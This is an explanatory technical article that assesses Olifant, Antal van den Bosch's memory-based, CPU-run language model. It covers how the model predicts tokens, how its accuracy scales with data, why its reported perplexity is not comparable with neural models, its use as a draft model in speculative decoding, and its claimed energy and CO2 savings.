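# Antal van den Bosch's memory-based language models: the case for Olifant as a low-energy, explainable alternative

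## What van den Bosch proposes and how Olifant works

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all widely used language models are neural networks, trained and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. Olifant, whose name is Dutch for elephant, is a language model without a neural network. It keeps its training text in memory as a huge collection of short examples and predicts the next word from the examples that most resemble the text so far. It runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) with a good deal of working memory. Antal van den Bosch, professor of Language, Communication and Computation at Utrecht University, released it in October 2025. The accompanying paper, *Memory-based Language Models* (van den Bosch, Risco Patón and colleagues, 2025), explains the method and compares it with some older neural models.

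Olifant predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It borrows its list of 50,257 tokens from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. On that list, "synthesized" is two tokens, "synthes" and "ized". In next-token prediction, a model takes the tokens so far and produces a set of candidates for the next one, each with a count or a probability. To write a text, it appends one of the candidates and predicts again. Olifant and neural models both work this way, but they produce the candidates differently. GPT-2 and today's leading models use the Transformer, a neural network design from 2017 whose attention mechanism draws information from a long stretch of preceding text (1,024 tokens in GPT-2). A Transformer stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numbers, which training adjusts little by little.

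Van den Bosch makes the fairly modest proposal that an old idea in language modelling deserves another look. In a comment on the page for *Memory-based Language Models* (2025) on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, he wrote that the history of language models "is littered with ideas and innovations that do not rely on GPUs", and that he and his colleagues had dusted off some old code to demonstrate the point. Utrecht University's *Olifant*, an announcement for a lecture and demonstration, likewise describes the program as "not a new discovery" and as a revived 20-year-old idea. *Memory-based Language Models* does not claim to match current neural models, and concedes that its best results only approach those of GPT-2. It argues for the approach on the grounds that predictions improve steadily with more data, training takes an estimated thousandth of the electricity, and a user can see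 which stored examples led to a prediction.

### From memory-based learning to Olifant

The idea comes from memory-based learning, which van den Bosch has worked on since the early 1990s with Walter Daelemans, a computational linguist at the University of Antwerp. In *Memory-Based Learning*, Daelemans and van den Bosch (2009) describe learning as storing examples and processing as reasoning by similarity to them. They contrast this with methods that distil examples into rules, decision trees or neural networks and then discard the examples. They argue that rare and atypical examples are often an essential part of what there is to learn in language, so a method that smooths them away as noise loses that part.

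Olifant uses k-nearest neighbour classification, which statisticians have known since the 1950s. Classification means giving a case one label from a fixed set. A k-nearest neighbour classifier finds the k stored cases most similar to a new case and gives it the most frequent label among them. In Daelemans and van den Bosch's version, k is the number of nearest distances instead of the number of examples. All the Olifant experiments use k = 1, so every stored case at the smallest distance gets a vote, however many there are.

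Much of their early work concerned tasks with few labels, such as choosing the right sound for a letter in a word. Word prediction has tens of thousands, because every word in the vocabulary is a possible label. Van den Bosch (2005), in *Scalable classification-based word prediction and confusible correction*, showed that a fast approximation of the method could handle this many, training on up to 30 million words of Reuters newswire. (The journal issue is dated 2005, but the Olifant paper cites the article as 2006.) The main interest then was spelling correction, such as telling "then" from "than", so most of the experiments used seven words on either side of a gap. A variant used only the words to the left, as present-day language models do. A workshop paper followed in June 2006.

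Van den Bosch and Peter Berck, who is now at Lund University and co-authored the Olifant paper, turned the predictor into a program named WOPR, for Word Predictor. In *Memory-Based Machine Translation and Language Modeling* (2009), they used it in a translation system to score candidate sentences for fluency. In their example, the context "I would like" returned 65 candidates, led by "to" with a count of 768, followed by "the" with 34 and "a" with 20. Development stopped in 2011, according to the project page, *WOPR*, which also announced the program's return and an interest in finding out what the fuss about large language models was.

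By then van den Bosch had also moved into research policy. He has sat on the board of the Dutch Research Council since July 2023, according to FEPS's short biography, *Antal van den Bosch*. Olifant keeps the classification engine of the earlier work, the open-source package TiMBL (Tilburg Memory-Based Learner). The main change is that the training sets are larger, now reaching about five billion tokens of educational web text.

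### Instances, distances and weights

Training starts by cutting text into instances, each made up of a fixed number of context tokens and the token that follows them, called the label. With a context of three tokens, the sentence "today it went well" yields the context "today it went" and the label "well". The window then moves forward one token to produce the next instance, and so on through the training text. Olifant's main experiments use a context of four tokens, and a later release, *OLIFANT EduFineweb Chatbot*, uses sixteen.

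Four invented instances with a context of three are enough to follow the rest of the procedure:

| Earliest token | Middle token | Last token | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| yesterday | she | went | home |
| yesterday | he | went | home |
| today | it | went | well |
| today | it | was | cold |

To find neighbours, the program needs a measure of how far a new context X lies from a stored context Y. Olifant uses the weighted overlap distance:

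Δ(X, Y) = w₁δ(x₁, y₁) + w₂δ(x₂, y₂) + … + wₙδ(xₙ, yₙ)

Here n is the number of context positions, xᵢ and yᵢ are the tokens at position i in X and Y, and wᵢ is the weight of that position. The term δ(xᵢ, yᵢ) is 0 if the two tokens are identical and 1 otherwise. The distance is therefore the sum of the weights of the positions where the contexts differ. This measure ignores similarity between tokens, so "she" is as far from "he" as from "cold". TiMBL also has a metric that treats two tokens as close if similar labels tend to follow them, but the Olifant experiments did not use it.

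The weights reflect the fact that some positions tell more about the next token than others. Olifant measures this with the gain ratio, which the computer scientist Ross Quinlan introduced for decision trees:

wᵢ = [H(C) − Σᵥ P(v) × H(C|v)] / si(i)

C is the set of possible next tokens. Its entropy, H(C) = −Σ P(c) log P(c), is the uncertainty about the next token before any context is known. The sum runs over every next token c, and P(c) is the share of instances that end in c. Σᵥ runs over every token v that occurs at position i, P(v) is the share of instances with v in that position, and H(C|v) is the uncertainty that remains once v is known. The numerator is therefore the information gain, the average drop in uncertainty from looking at position i. The denominator, si(i), is the entropy of the position itself, −Σᵥ P(v) log P(v), which is large when many different tokens occur there.

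The four instances show why the divisor matters. Half of them end in "home", a quarter in "well" and a quarter in "cold", so H(C) is 1.5 bits. Knowing the last token reduces this uncertainty by 0.81 bits on average, and knowing the middle token reduces it by 1 bit, so information gain alone would rank the middle position above the last. But the middle position has three values across four instances, and a position with many values splits the data into small groups that look predictable by chance. Its own entropy is 1.5 bits, compared with 0.81 for the last position. Dividing each position's gain by its entropy gives the last position a weight of 1 and the middle one a weight of 0.67. The earliest position also has a weight of 1.

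That final figure is a quirk of such a tiny sample. Van den Bosch and colleagues report that, on real text, positions always rank by how close they are to the token being predicted, with the nearest first. The example below assumes this order when it builds and searches the index, and uses the calculated weights only for distances.

### The prefix trie

Comparing each new context with every stored one would be far too slow, since a billion instances with four positions each could require four billion comparisons for a single token. Olifant therefore stores the instances in a prefix trie, a tree-shaped index that Donald Knuth described in 1973. Each level of the tree corresponds to one context position, in gain ratio order, and instances that share tokens share a path.

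For the four instances, the top node holds the next-token counts for the whole collection, with "home" twice, "well" once and "cold" once. It has one branch for each last token, "went" and "was". The node for "went" holds "home" twice and "well" once, and the node for "was" holds "cold" once. The "went" node has branches for the middle tokens "she", "he" and "it", which lead to the earliest tokens. Every node holds the next-token counts for the instances that pass through it, so the program can make a prediction wherever a search stops.

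### Three ways to search it

Olifant has three prediction modes. IGTree is the fastest, IB1-IG is the slowest, and TRIBL2 is a hybrid of the two.

IGTree follows a single path down from the top and never backtracks. It finds "went", looks below it for "everything", finds no such branch and stops. The counts at "went" are two for "home" and one for "well", so it predicts "home" without looking at the word "today".

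This procedure resembles a much older method, the back-off n-gram model, which counts short word sequences and uses a shorter sequence whenever it has no record of the longer one. Van den Bosch (2006) stated in *All-word prediction as the ultimate confusable disambiguation* that IGTree is functionally equivalent to such a model, with the position weights determining the order in which it drops context. In its fastest mode, Olifant is therefore the kind of language model that was standard before neural networks, though the trie makes it efficient to use longer contexts than those models usually had.

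TRIBL2 begins in the same way and also finds no match below "went". It then searches for the nearest neighbour among the three instances under the last node it matched: "yesterday she went", "yesterday he went" and "today it went". All three differ from the new context in the middle position, but "today it went" is closest because it shares "today", so TRIBL2 predicts "well".

IB1-IG does the neighbour search over the entire collection, with these results:

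| Stored context | Tokens that differ | Distance | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| today it went | it | 0.67 | well |
| yesterday she went | yesterday, she | 1.67 | home |
| yesterday he went | yesterday, he | 1.67 | home |
| today it was | it, was | 1.67 | cold |

It too predicts "well", and would with any positive weights, because every other stored context has the same mismatch in the middle and at least one more. IB1-IG saves some work by skipping any part of the trie that cannot contain a closer neighbour than those it has already found, but it still has to go through the trie many times for one prediction.

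TRIBL2 and IB1-IG can make different predictions. Given the context "yesterday she was", TRIBL2 matches "was" but fails to find "she" below it. This leaves only "today it was", so it predicts "cold". IB1-IG also considers "yesterday she went", which differs only in the last token and has a distance of 1, compared with 1.67 for "today it was", so it predicts "home". TRIBL2 is faster because it restricts its search by matching the nearest tokens first, but this can exclude a good match elsewhere in the collection.

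### Why IGTree's tries are so much smaller

IB1-IG and TRIBL2 need the complete trie because any stored token may count in a comparison. IGTree needs only the nodes that would change its prediction. It can leave out a node whose most frequent next token is the same as its parent's, because a search that stops at the parent gives the same top prediction.

Van den Bosch illustrated this in 2005 with seven fragments, one for each pronoun, such as "I say so" and "he says so", in which a program has to choose between "say" and "says". "Say" is more common, with four cases against three, so the top node predicts "say". The branches for "I", "you", "we" and "they" make the same prediction, so they can be removed. The level for the word "so" can also be removed, because it adds nothing once the pronoun is known. Four of the fifteen nodes remain, and together they predict "say" unless the word to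 the left is "he", "she" or "it".

In the example with "went", IGTree removes the branches for "she" and "he" because both predict "home", as "went" already does. IGTree keeps the branch for "it" because that branch predicts "well". The "went" node makes the same prediction as the top node, but IGTree keeps it because the path to the "it" branch runs through it. This reduces the trie from eleven nodes to four. Tries built from real text contain many such redundant branches, and van den Bosch and colleagues found that IGTree's tries were 90 to 95% smaller than TRIBL2's for the same training data.

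Van den Bosch called this compression lossless in the earlier papers, while the Olifant paper calls it lossy. Both descriptions are fair. The pruned tree can still reproduce the label of every training example, as long as no two examples have the same context but different labels. However, pruning removes most of the stored context, so the system can no longer search for neighbours or show them to a user.

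### One pass over the data

A Transformer learns by repeatedly predicting text, measuring the error and adjusting its parameters slightly, often going over the same text several times. Instead of making such repeated corrections, Olifant reads the text, collects the counts for the gain ratios once for the entire training set, stores each instance in the trie and saves the result to disk. The work grows in direct proportion to the number of instances. With IB1-IG and TRIBL2, a user can also load a saved trie and add more text, because a new instance only adds counts and branches to the existing ones.

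The developers of a Transformer choose the amount of training data, the number of parameters and the amount of training computation separately. For Olifant, the amount of data determines the other two. In the paper's words, "the model equals the data". This makes scaling easy to study, because a researcher only has to add text and measure the predictions again.

The model also grows with its training set. TRIBL2's trie for one billion tokens has about 1.43 billion nodes, which at 40 bytes each take up about 53 gigabytes of memory. Two billion tokens take 93 gigabytes. The largest models available when the paper came out needed roughly 256 gigabytes to run, far more than an ordinary laptop has, and the authors cite memory as the reason they had not built larger ones.

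## How well Olifant predicts, and whether it could replace a neural model

Van den Bosch and colleagues measured Olifant's next-token accuracy, the share of tokens in unseen text that the model's top prediction gets right. They trained it on up to about five billion tokens from EduFineWeb, a collection of educational web text, and tested it on another 512,660 tokens from the same collection. They also ran four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-Neo, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI, on the same test text with the same tokenizer. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the largest GPT-Neo has 2.7 billion.

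At 100 million training tokens, Olifant's three prediction modes were about equally accurate. The longer learning curve is for TRIBL2, the hybrid mode, because IGTree's results went only as far as 100 million tokens when the paper came out. A line fitted to TRIBL2's measurements gives an accuracy of about 23% at 100 million tokens and 30% at five billion.

The GPT models did better, but the paper plots their accuracies in a graph without listing the numbers. *Eco-friendly LLMs* (Risco Patón, 2025), a Utrecht University thesis, found the same ranking and gives IGTree's accuracy as 9 to 18%. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) measured 48.3% for a GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters and 54.7% for one with 1.3 billion. The test text came from the Pile, on which EleutherAI had trained GPT-Neo, and this probably helped. Olifant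 had the same advantage, since its test and training texts also came from the same source. The 2022 paper also cites 36% for GPT-2 on a podcast transcript. All three GPT figures are higher than Olifant's 30%, but they give only a rough idea of the gap because accuracy depends a good deal on the text.

### What more training data would bring

In van den Bosch's experiments of 2006, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time he multiplied the training text by ten. That pattern is a straight line when accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of the training set size. For all the TRIBL2 measurements together, the line is:

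accuracy = −0.1006 + 0.0178 ln(N)

N is the number of training tokens and ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(10) is about 2.30, a tenfold increase in text adds 0.0178 × 2.30 = 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points. The measurements, however, bend upward at around one billion tokens. Van den Bosch and colleagues therefore fitted a separate line to the five measurements from that size on:

accuracy = −0.3960 + 0.0316 ln(N)

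This line rises 7.3 points for every tenfold increase. Based on it, they suggest that four tokens of context may be enough to approach or even surpass the older GPT models. The table gives the accuracy each line implies.

| Training tokens | Line through all measurements | Line from one billion tokens on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 26.8% | 25.9% |
| 5 billion | 29.7% | 31.0% |
| 360 billion | 37.3% | 44.5% |
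| 1 trillion | 39.2% | 47.7% |

From one to five billion tokens, the lines are only about a point apart. Nearly all of the 8.5-point difference at a trillion tokens comes from extending them to 200 times the size of the largest training set.

The steeper line is the weaker basis for a forecast because it rests on only five points covering a fivefold range. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over so short a range, so the very high correlation (r = 0.9993) is weak evidence that the trend will continue. The researchers also chose the line's starting point after seeing the bend, whose cause they leave to future work. Chance in the test set is unlikely to explain the bend, since with this many test tokens it would shift an accuracy of 30% by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Overlap between the training and test data could explain it, because many web pages have near-copies and a larger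 training set is more likely to contain a near-copy of a test page. The paper describes no check for this.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) did make such a check in *Infini-gram*, and their results can be compared with Olifant's projected accuracy. They built n-gram models, which predict from counts of exact token sequences, on as many as five trillion tokens. For the accuracy test, they built them on 360 billion tokens of the Pile, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. Their unbounded model finds the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs in the training data and predicts from what followed it there. It predicted 47% of tokens correctly, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model, which, like Olifant, uses four tokens of context.

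At 360 billion tokens, the steeper line would put TRIBL2 at 44.5%. With four tokens of context, it would then nearly match the unbounded model, which typically used six or more, and far exceed the 29% of the 5-gram model, which also used four. That is hard to believe, though the comparison is loose. Liu and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if the right token had a probability above 0.5. This lowers the unbounded model's score only slightly, because that model has a single candidate in more than half of cases. A 5-gram model often divides its probability among many candidates, so the right token can rank first with a probability well below 0.5, and 29% probably understates the model's accuracy. The tokenizer and text also differed, and TRIBL2 can use partial matches that an n-gram model ignores. Even so, 39% looks like the safer forecast for a trillion tokens. Testing it would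 take tens of terabytes of memory at TRIBL2's present rate.

### Why Olifant's perplexity scores look so good

Accuracy only considers a model's top guess. Researchers more often use perplexity, which takes account of how much probability the model gave to the correct token:

perplexity = 2^L, where L = −(1/T) Σ log₂ pᵢ

T is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position i. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

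The paper's perplexities for TRIBL2 and IB1-IG cannot be compared with those for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, although they are considerably lower. GPT-2 gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, whereas TRIBL2 gives probability only to tokens it finds among the nearest neighbours. Half of TRIBL2's predictions have six candidates or fewer, and often the correct token is not one of them, so its probability is zero. A single such token would make the perplexity of the entire text infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Van den Bosch and colleagues left these tokens out of the calculation.

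The scores exclude every case in which the model gave the correct token zero probability. At 100 million training tokens, that excluded most of the test, because TRIBL2 gave a non-zero probability to only 41.9% of the correct tokens and IGTree to 49.6%. With 5.5 billion training tokens, the share for TRIBL2 rose to 63%. The paper discloses all this and explains that the scores are low because the models divide their probability among only a few candidate tokens.

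Leaving out the zero probabilities can have a large effect on perplexity, as an invented example shows. Suppose a text has ten tokens. One model gives four of the correct tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other six a probability of zero. Another gives all ten a probability of 1/8. If the zeros are left out, the first model has a perplexity of 2 and the second has 8, even though only the first ruled out any correct tokens. A fairer test would reserve a small probability for every token in Olifant's vocabulary, as n-gram models have long done. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with their unbounded model and reported perplexity only for mixtures of it with a neural model.

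Because Olifant's candidate lists are short, TRIBL2 and IGTree predict rare tokens more often than the smallest GPT-2 does. *The Predictability-Diversity Trade-Off in Language Modeling* (Buijse, 2025), another Utrecht thesis, also found that TiMBL's predictions had a richer vocabulary, while GPT-2's were more accurate.

### The limit of four tokens

Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute GPT-2's remaining lead to its much longer context of 1,024 tokens. Oh and Linzen (2026) similarly give stronger short-term memory as one reason current models predict upcoming words much better than human readers do.

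Widening Olifant's context window beyond a few tokens has not helped much. With one token of context, TRIBL2's accuracy levelled off at about 16%, however much training text the researchers added. With two tokens, it took more training text to level off. Windows of three, four and five tokens gave almost the same results up to 100 million training instances, so the researchers settled on four. When they tried windows of up to sixteen tokens, IGTree's tries grew but its predictions hardly improved, while TRIBL2 became slower and slightly more accurate.

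Long sequences rarely recur exactly. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) found that 60% of the eight-token sequences in a 529-million-token collection of simple synthetic stories occurred only once. Count-based prediction from the longest match improved up to sequences of four tokens and then got worse, while deep Transformers kept improving up to 32 tokens, the longest sequences in the study. A Transformer can treat different wordings of a similar context alike, so the exact sequence does not need to have appeared in its training data. Olifant tolerates mismatches, but it treats every mismatched token as equally wrong.

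Longer matches become more common as the training text grows. In the 360 billion tokens that Liu and colleagues used, over 90% of test tokens had an exact match for at least the four preceding tokens. When the match was fifteen tokens or longer, the unbounded model was right over 75% of the time. So although van den Bosch and colleagues found four tokens about as good as five on their training sets, this may well not hold at a trillion tokens. If it doesn't, a four-token Olifant would level off below its projected accuracy, and a wider window would help more than it does now.

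The paper proposes several remedies. One is to add the wider context as a "bag of words", a record of which words occurred earlier without their exact positions. Another is to store the user's prompt as new examples and give them more weight than the training text, somewhat as attention does in a Transformer. Switching to TiMBL's other distance measure could let the program treat "she" as closer to "he" than to "cold". Finally, the program could consult neighbours at more than one distance and give the farther ones less weight. Preliminary experiments with this last change showed a small benefit. The paper reports no results for the others.

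### Replacing a neural model

Van den Bosch and colleagues report no results on standard task benchmarks, such as tests of question answering or reasoning. They name GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tests, as a next step. They argue that next-token prediction is a valid benchmark in itself, because it reveals differences between small models that would all score at baseline on harder tasks. Measuring next-token prediction is a reasonable way to study learning curves, but it doesn't show whether Olifant can do any of the things people use language models for.

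Next-token accuracy is a poor guide to whether Olifant could replace a neural model. Shlegeris and colleagues had 60 people play a next-token guessing game on web text. The players averaged 29% accuracy, well below even the smallest GPT-Neo model, yet they could follow instructions and answer questions far better than it could. Olifant's similar score on its own test is therefore not evidence that it shares the players' abilities.

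GPT-2 is also a weak standard of comparison. It could do little beyond continuing a passage of text, while the leading models of 2026 often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. On present evidence, Olifant cannot replace a current neural model for general use, and more training text alone seems unlikely to change this. It could still replace one in tasks that only require next-word prediction, such as text completion, if somewhat lower accuracy is acceptable.

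### Assisting a neural model

Combining memory-based and neural models is more promising than replacing one with the other. In 2020, Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues described nearest neighbour language models, which blend a neural model's probabilities with those from a neighbour search. The search compares the neural network's internal representations of contexts instead of their tokens, so differently worded contexts can match. According to van den Bosch and colleagues, the neighbours were most useful for rare continuations.

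Liu and colleagues obtained a similar benefit from plain counts. They mixed the two sets of probabilities:

P = λP∞ + (1 − λ)P_neural

P∞ comes from the unbounded n-gram model, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets that model's weight in the mixture. The mixture reduced perplexity by up to 73%, and it helped even when the neural model had 70 billion parameters. The two kinds of model make different mistakes. On the tokens the neural models predicted worst, the n-gram model was right more than 20% of the time.

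Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The Count*, use the counts at the network's input rather than its output. Their method, COUNT, starts with a table of token sequences and the few tokens that most often follow each. At every step, the program looks up the latest tokens in the table. It then takes the network's own numerical representations of the likely next tokens, weights them by frequency and adds them to the input. During training, the network can learn how much to rely on this forecast.

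The largest table took up 797 gigabytes of ordinary memory and no GPU memory. Magnusson and colleagues trained models with 60 million to one billion parameters. They estimate that a standard Transformer would need 46 to 89% more computation to predict text as well as COUNT, and 6 to 56% more to match it on the reference answers to a range of tasks. Mixing in the counts at the output, as Liu and colleagues did, brought smaller gains. COUNT does not use Olifant, and a billion parameters is small by current standards. But COUNT's table holds much the same information as an Olifant trie, and the results show that such information can considerably reduce the training a neural network needs.

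Van den Bosch and colleagues had a different role in mind for Olifant itself, as the draft model in speculative decoding. In this technique, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from its own prediction, then continues from there. A fast but fairly inaccurate predictor suits this role because its wrong guesses waste only a little time and never reach the reader.

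van den Bosch (2026), in *Towards Green Text Generation*, tried this with Mistral-7B, a neural model from 2023, on a desktop Mac. He trained four Olifant models in IGTree mode, one each on encyclopedia articles, medical papers, EU legislation and general web text. For comparison he used TinyLlama, a small neural model, and a simple 4-gram model that learns from the text in progress. These are the results on legal text with drafts of three tokens:

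| Draft model | Draft tokens accepted | Speed without cache | Speed with cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olifant, EU legislation | 38.1% | 2.06× | 1.25× |
| Olifant, general web text | 18.8% | 1.52× | 1.09× |
| 4-gram | 24.7% | 1.03× | 1.04× |
| TinyLlama | 21.1% | 1.15× | 0.41× |

Speeds are relative to Mistral working alone under the same conditions. The cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, so Mistral doesn't have to reprocess the entire text at every step. Without the cache, checking a few extra tokens takes almost no extra time, and drafts of eight tokens raised the best speed to 2.43×. But the cache alone made Mistral about seven times faster on legal text, so anyone with enough memory would use it, which makes the 1.25× achieved with the cache the more relevant result.

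With a cache, checking each extra token takes significant computation. If checking a token took as much computation as generating it, a draft of k tokens would help only when Mistral accepted at least about k/(k + 1) of them, or 75% for a draft of three. Van den Bosch lowered this threshold by comparing the first draft token with a prediction that Mistral has already made. If that token is wrong, the program discards the draft with no extra computation. In practice, drafting then helped once Mistral accepted the first token more than about 20 to 25% of the time. Only the Olifant model trained on legislation reached this rate, and only on legal text. With the cache on, the medical and encyclopedia models gained at most 9% on their own subjects.

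The legislation model had the smallest training set of the four, at 94 million tokens. The web model had over a billion and did not come first on any subject. For drafting, a close match between training text and task mattered more than the amount of training text. Legislation is also unusually formulaic. In the test, 73.6% of the distinct four-token sequences in a legal text also appeared in other legal texts, compared with 14.9% for medical text. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training text, and van den Bosch has not yet tested legal documents from elsewhere.

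Drafting also loses Olifant's explainability. The finished text is what Mistral would produce alone, apart from occasional rounding differences, so Olifant's stored examples cannot explain why Mistral produced a particular word.

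## How much energy Olifant saves

Van den Bosch and colleagues estimate that Olifant emits 10 to 100 times less greenhouse gas than a neural language model when it generates text, and about 1,000 times less during training. They give emissions in CO2 equivalent, the mass of CO2 that would have the same warming effect, and calculate them from electricity use. For text generation, they had each model predict the 512,660 tokens of the test text and divided the total by the number of tokens:

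| Model | CO2 equivalent per token |
|---|---|
| IGTree, 500 million training tokens | 0.026 mg |
| TRIBL2, 500 million training tokens | 0.128 mg |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 3.155 mg |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 5.221 mg |

GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, emits about 25 times as much per token as TRIBL2 and 121 times as much as IGTree. Most of the difference comes from speed, because a slower model keeps the computer busy for longer. With 100 million training tokens, IGTree predicted 739 tokens a second and TRIBL2 118, and both were faster than any of the GPT models on ordinary processors. IB1-IG, the full neighbour search, took nearly a second per token and would need almost six days for the test text, so only the two faster modes save energy. Their emissions for the test text stayed below 200 grams even with the largest training sets. Each result comes from a single run,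 because the researchers wanted to save electricity.

Training on 100 million tokens took TRIBL2 33 minutes and emitted 13.7 grams. IGTree took slightly longer and emitted 14.0 grams.

### How CodeCarbon arrives at these figures

Van den Bosch and colleagues used CodeCarbon, an open-source program that samples a computer's power draw, by default every 15 seconds, and adds it up over time. It then applies a simple formula:

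emissions = electricity used × carbon intensity

The server was in Germany, where the carbon intensity of electricity in 2024 was 344 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour (kWh). TRIBL2's 13.7 grams therefore correspond to 0.04 kWh, an average of about 72 watts over the 33 minutes.

CodeCarbon reads the processor's power from hardware counters where it can. Those counters don't cover the memory chips, so it estimates their power. Version 3, which the researchers used, estimates the number of memory modules from the total amount of memory and assigns 5 watts to each of the first four, with less for each further module. In CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, the developers acknowledge that the code gives no source for these values and note that the estimate is 38 watts both for a server with 128 gigabytes of memory and for one with a terabyte.

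If Olifant's server had either of those amounts, more than half of its 72 watts during training was an assumed figure for memory. Even if the memory drew twice as much, training emissions would rise by only about half, too little to matter when the emissions being compared differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Such an error would matter more for much larger models, whose memory needs far more power. CodeCarbon also leaves out disks, network equipment and, by default, cooling. For text generation, these omissions affect both Olifant and the GPT models, because they ran on the same server.

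### Text generation on a GPU

The GPT models in the table ran on 16 processor cores, without a GPU. This makes the measurements directly comparable, but people normally run such models on GPUs. Van den Bosch and colleagues report that GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, used about a third as much electricity on a T4, a data-centre GPU from 2018.

They don't list emissions for GPT-2 small, but they give a rule of thumb for estimating them. On processor cores, a GPT model emitted roughly one kilogram over the test text for every billion parameters. GPT-2 small would then emit about 124 grams on processor cores and a third of that, 41 grams, on the GPU. The totals below for the other models are the per-token figures multiplied by 512,660.

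| Model | Hardware | Emissions over the test text |
|---|---|---|
| IGTree | CPU | 13 g |
| GPT-2 small | T4 GPU | 41 g (rough estimate) |
| TRIBL2 | CPU | 66 g |
| GPT-2 small | CPU | 124 g (rough estimate) |
| GPT-2 XL | CPU | 1,617 g |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | CPU | 2,677 g |

On a GPU, GPT-2 small probably emits less than TRIBL2, and it predicts more accurately. IGTree still emits only about a third as much as GPT-2 small. The rule of thumb is accurate to within 8% for the two large models, but it may be less accurate for a small one. If GPT-2 small emitted 50% more than the rule implies, its emissions would roughly match TRIBL2's.

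The claimed saving of 10 to 100 times therefore depends on comparing Olifant with the larger GPT models, run without a GPU. Compared with GPT-2 small on ordinary processors, TRIBL2 uses about half the energy and IGTree about a ninth. The rule of thumb implies that the computation a Transformer needs grows in proportion to its number of parameters, whereas Risco Patón described it as growing exponentially.

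Both Olifant and the models it is compared with could run more efficiently than they did in these measurements. Newer GPUs do more work per watt than a T4, and any GPU is more efficient when it handles many requests together. TiMBL, the software Olifant runs on, can also spread predictions over several processor cores. The saving is most convincing for IGTree on a machine without a GPU, in a task such as text completion.

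### The comparison with BLOOM

The thousandfold saving in training comes from a comparison with BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022). Van den Bosch and colleagues assume that training Olifant emits 140 grams of CO2 per billion tokens. Training it on the 350 billion tokens they give for BLOOM would then emit 49 kilograms, about as much as an average new European car emits over 523 kilometres. Training BLOOM emitted an estimated 24.7 tonnes. That is about 500 times as much, which they round up to three orders of magnitude.

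The ratio is larger than 1,000 for electricity, though, because BLOOM's developers trained it in France, where the grid's carbon intensity is only 57 grams per kWh, a sixth of the German figure. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, multiplied 1.08 million GPU hours by each GPU's rated power of 400 watts to get 433,196 kWh. Olifant's 49 kilograms correspond to about 142 kWh at the German figure of 344 grams per kWh. BLOOM therefore used about 3,000 times as much electricity as Olifant would on the same amount of text.

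Emissions are a poor basis for comparing training methods unless the electricity grids are the same. For this reason, Meta's researchers applied the US average carbon intensity to every model they compared in *LLaMA* (2023). *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) puts BLOOM's emissions at 220 tonnes, compared with published estimates of 50 to 80 tonnes, because it assumes a different location and electricity mix.

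The estimates also differ in what they include, but this matters less. Luccioni and colleagues put BLOOM's total at 50.5 tonnes after adding 11.2 tonnes for making the equipment and 14.6 for the electricity the computing centre used to keep its machines and cooling running. Van den Bosch and colleagues count neither manufacturing nor cooling for Olifant, so BLOOM's lower figure of 24.7 tonnes is the fairer comparison. That figure also leaves out BLOOM's trial runs, and such runs can account for at least half of a model's total training footprint.

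The 49-kilogram figure is less certain, because BLOOM's training set of 350 billion tokens is 3,500 times as large as the largest one with published emissions, which has 100 million. Van den Bosch and colleagues list two sizes, 4.9 million and 100 million tokens. From the smaller to the larger, the text grew 20-fold and TRIBL2's training time 19-fold, but its emissions grew 27-fold. Training time seems to grow in proportion to the text, as they assume, and at that rate 350 billion tokens would take a single server about 81 days. Electricity per token, however, rose by about a third.

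### Memory at BLOOM's scale

A server that trained Olifant on 350 billion tokens would also need far more memory than the server used in the measurements. TRIBL2's trie grows a little more slowly than the text, from 53 gigabytes at one billion tokens to 93 at two billion, because some new examples share branches with old ones.

The memory needed for 350 billion tokens depends on whether that slowdown continues. The trie grew by a factor of 1.75 when the text doubled from one to two billion tokens. If it grows by the same factor with every further doubling, it will reach about 165 billion nodes, or roughly 7 terabytes. If it instead stays at its two-billion-token average of 1.25 nodes per token, it will need about 18 terabytes. The largest machines available to the researchers have 8 terabytes of memory.

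With IGTree's pruning, a finished model would take up about 0.3 to 1.8 terabytes. IGTree may still need the full amount during training, since it appears to build the trie before pruning it. BLOOM is much more compact. Luccioni and colleagues ran it on 16 GPUs with 40 gigabytes of memory each, 640 gigabytes in total. GPT-2 small needs about half a gigabyte at the usual four bytes per parameter, a hundredth of what TRIBL2 needs after training on a billion tokens.

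Ordinary memory is cheaper than GPU memory, but it draws power for as long as the machine is on. Under CodeCarbon's formula, 7 to 18 terabytes of memory in 128-gigabyte modules would draw roughly 200 to 500 watts. Over 81 days, the memory alone would use between 400 and 1,000 kWh, several times the 142 kWh implied for the entire training run. BLOOM would then have used about 400 to 1,000 times as much electricity as Olifant, instead of 3,000 times. This estimate is pessimistic because spreading the work over more cores would shorten the run, and an operator could add memory as the trie grew.

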